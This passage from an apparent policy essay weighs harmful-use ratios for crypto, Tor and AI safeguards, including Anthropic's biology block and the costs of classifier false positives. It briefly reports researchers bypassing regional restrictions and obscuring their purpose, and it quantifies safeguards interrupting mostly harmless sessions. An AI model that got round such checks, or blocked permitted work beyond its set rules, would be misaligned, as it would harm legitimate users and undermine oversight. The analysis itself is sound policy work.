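Chainalysis's figures also grow as it identifies more addresses. It first reported $24.2 billion for 2023 and raised that to $46.1 billion a year later. Its first estimate for 2024, $40.9 billion, is 11% below the revised 2023 figure but 69% above the first one, and Chainalysis thought 2024 was probably a record. Its competitor TRM Labs raised its 2023 estimate from $34.8 billion to over $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*.

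The denominators of these ratios also change. TRM Labs announced in *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* that it would leave out activity it considers economically meaningless, and would also compare illicit funds with the money flowing out of exchanges and similar businesses. The same $158 billion in illicit funds would be 1.6% of $10 trillion in transfers but 3.2% of $5 trillion.

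People used each kind of figure for a different purpose. Putniņš told his university's news service that there were now "hard facts" to inform policymaking, regulation and surveillance (UTS, 2019). The fact-checking site Gigafact used the 46% to support a claim that people often use bitcoin for crime, and stated it in the present tense, though the data ended in 2017. Transparency International U.S. (2026) was more careful in a July policy paper, which cites both record illicit flows and a falling illicit share and says that no single estimate captures the scale precisely.

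Under the threshold rule, a 46% harmful share justifies blocking if a harmful transaction does at least about 1.2 times as much damage as a legitimate one does good, while a 0.14% share requires about 700 times as much. Neither share describes the people a particular rule would stop. A rule requiring exchanges to identify their customers, for instance, would miss criminals who pay each other directly from wallets they control.

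### Tor

Tor is free software that hides who is visiting which website by passing the traffic through several volunteers' computers. People use it to get around censorship, and criminals use it to hide. Some sites, called onion services, are reachable only through Tor.

In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries* (2020), Jardine, Lindner and Owenson estimated how many Tor users were probably doing something illicit. They ran a small fraction of the computers through which people enter the network, which let them see whether a user was connecting to an onion service, but not which one. In the average country on an average day, about 6.7% of users connected to an onion service. The share was 7.8% in countries that Freedom House rates as free and 4.8% in those it rates as not free.

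The researchers treated visits to onion services as probably illicit and visits to ordinary websites as probably legitimate. The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, told the news site Ars Technica that this assumption was flawed. Facebook, the BBC, the New York Times and platforms for whistleblowers all ran onion services.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads 6.7% as the share of users who are criminals, but the researchers said only that illicit use was disproportionately common on onion services. The proxy can also undercount illicit use, because it classifies a hacker who uses Tor to attack an ordinary website as a legitimate user.

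If half of the visitors to onion services had lawful purposes, and nobody misused Tor on ordinary sites, the harmful share would be about 3.4%. Blocking Tor would then make sense only if a harmful user did at least 29 times as much damage as a legitimate user gained, compared with 14 times if the share were 6.7%.

The difference between countries is hard to use as a guide to policy. If a government in a free country concluded that Tor does it more harm than good and shut down the Tor computers on its territory, it would also cut off people in repressive countries who depend on them. The formula adds up benefits and damage without regard to who receives them, which is what many policy disputes are about. If a government instead targeted particular illegal onion services, the harmful share among visitors to those services would matter much more than the share among all Tor users.

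### What a ratio can decide

Publishing ratios can help set priorities, as the study of banned accounts did for Anthropic's classifiers, and show how much restrictions burden legitimate users. There is a real danger that counts of harm will reflect only the kinds of misuse companies already look for. The danger is much smaller for estimates of the burden on legitimate users, because these users are numerous and have good reason to complain.

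Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that less than 5% of sessions triggered Fable's safeguards on average. Suppose the rate was exactly 5%, one session in 10,000 was harmful, and the safeguards caught every harmful session. Then 499 of every 500 interrupted sessions were harmless. If L is 10,000 and B is 1, the interruptions were worthwhile, because they prevented 10,000 units of damage for every 499 units of lost benefit. If L is 100, they were not worthwhile, because they prevented only 100 units of damage for the same lost benefit.

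Ratios are of little use for catastrophic risks, where a single successful misuse could outweigh everything else. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) justifies this by the potentially catastrophic harm from misuse, without relying on any estimate of how many users were dangerous. WDBO quotes the company as saying that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can't give the same assurance about current ones.

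The evidence behind that judgement came from experiments. In one exercise described in the system card, biologists worked with AI experts and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable, to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant disease specialists. This is evidence about how much expertise the model can replace, and so about L. It is rough evidence because there were only six teams, but counting ordinary conversations would not have provided it.

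Individual biology cases can be ambiguous too. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic didn't know whether the researchers meant harm. It blocked them because they had bypassed its regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. If investigators can't classify a case after studying it closely, a classifier won't count such cases reliably.

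Usage data can still inform decisions about catastrophic risk by showing what a block costs. Suppose a block on biology stops ten million harmless requests a year, each worth $1. The block is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than one in 100,000. Nobody can measure that reduction precisely, but experts can at least discuss whether one that large is plausible.

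A company can also reduce the burden its safeguards place on legitimate users. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, which then sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but professional work in virology and toxicology still doesn't. The 85% figure measures the drop in interventions, not the share of the original interventions that were mistakes.

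The most practical objection is that companies can publish only the ratios that make them look good. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had less flattering ratios for other abilities when it published the one for scams. Suppose a company measures ten abilities, each with a true ratio of 1 to 1, and each estimate is equally likely to come out at double or half the truth. The chance that at least one comes out at 2 to 1 is 99.9%, so by publishing only its best result, the company would almost always look good without falsifying anything.

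Banning such figures would leave readers with anecdotes, which companies can select just as easily. It would be better for companies to announce in advance which abilities they will measure and how, then publish every result on a fixed schedule. They would still choose the definitions, so an auditor would need to see those too.

### What the law requires and what a regulator would need

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 already requires intermediary services, which transmit or store what their users provide, to report on content moderation at least once a year. The smallest are exempt. The reports must include the numbers of orders from authorities, the company's own restrictions on content or accounts, and complaints, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Online platforms and search engines that the EU designates as very large, with at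 least 45 million monthly users there, must report twice a year, assess the risks they pose to society and pay for independent audits.

These reports don't have to include the share of use that is harmful. A company can comply by counting the harmful use it caught, which leaves readers with the same problem as Anthropic's ban counts.

Other rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 (a 2025 law on the most advanced models), require developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. These reports can alert a government to a disaster or a near miss, but they don't cover ordinary use, so the government can't use them to calculate what share of AI use is harmful.

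To judge a restriction, a regulator would need several figures for each kind of request:

| Figure | What it would help to judge |
|---|---|
| Requests received, blocked and sent to a weaker model | How large the restriction is |
| Harmful share of a random sample of blocked requests | Whether the block is above the threshold |
| Harmful share of served requests, with the classifier's recall | How much misuse still gets through |
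| The same counts by account and, where possible, by person | Whether a few people cause most of the harm |
| Applications, rejections and later misuse in verified-access programs | Whether checks on identity work |
| Earlier periods recalculated with current methods | Whether a trend is real |

Abusers could learn from some of these figures which requests the company rarely catches. The company could give those figures to the regulator in confidence and publish a less detailed version.

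Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 random blocked requests for exploits and judge 30 of them harmful. The estimated harmful share is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.1% to 4.2%. Blocking is then justified if a harmful request does at least 32 times as much damage as a legitimate one does good. Given the interval, that threshold could be anywhere from 23 to 47 times. The regulator could ask the company for evidence that exploits are that damaging, and ask security professionals what legitimate work the block prevents.
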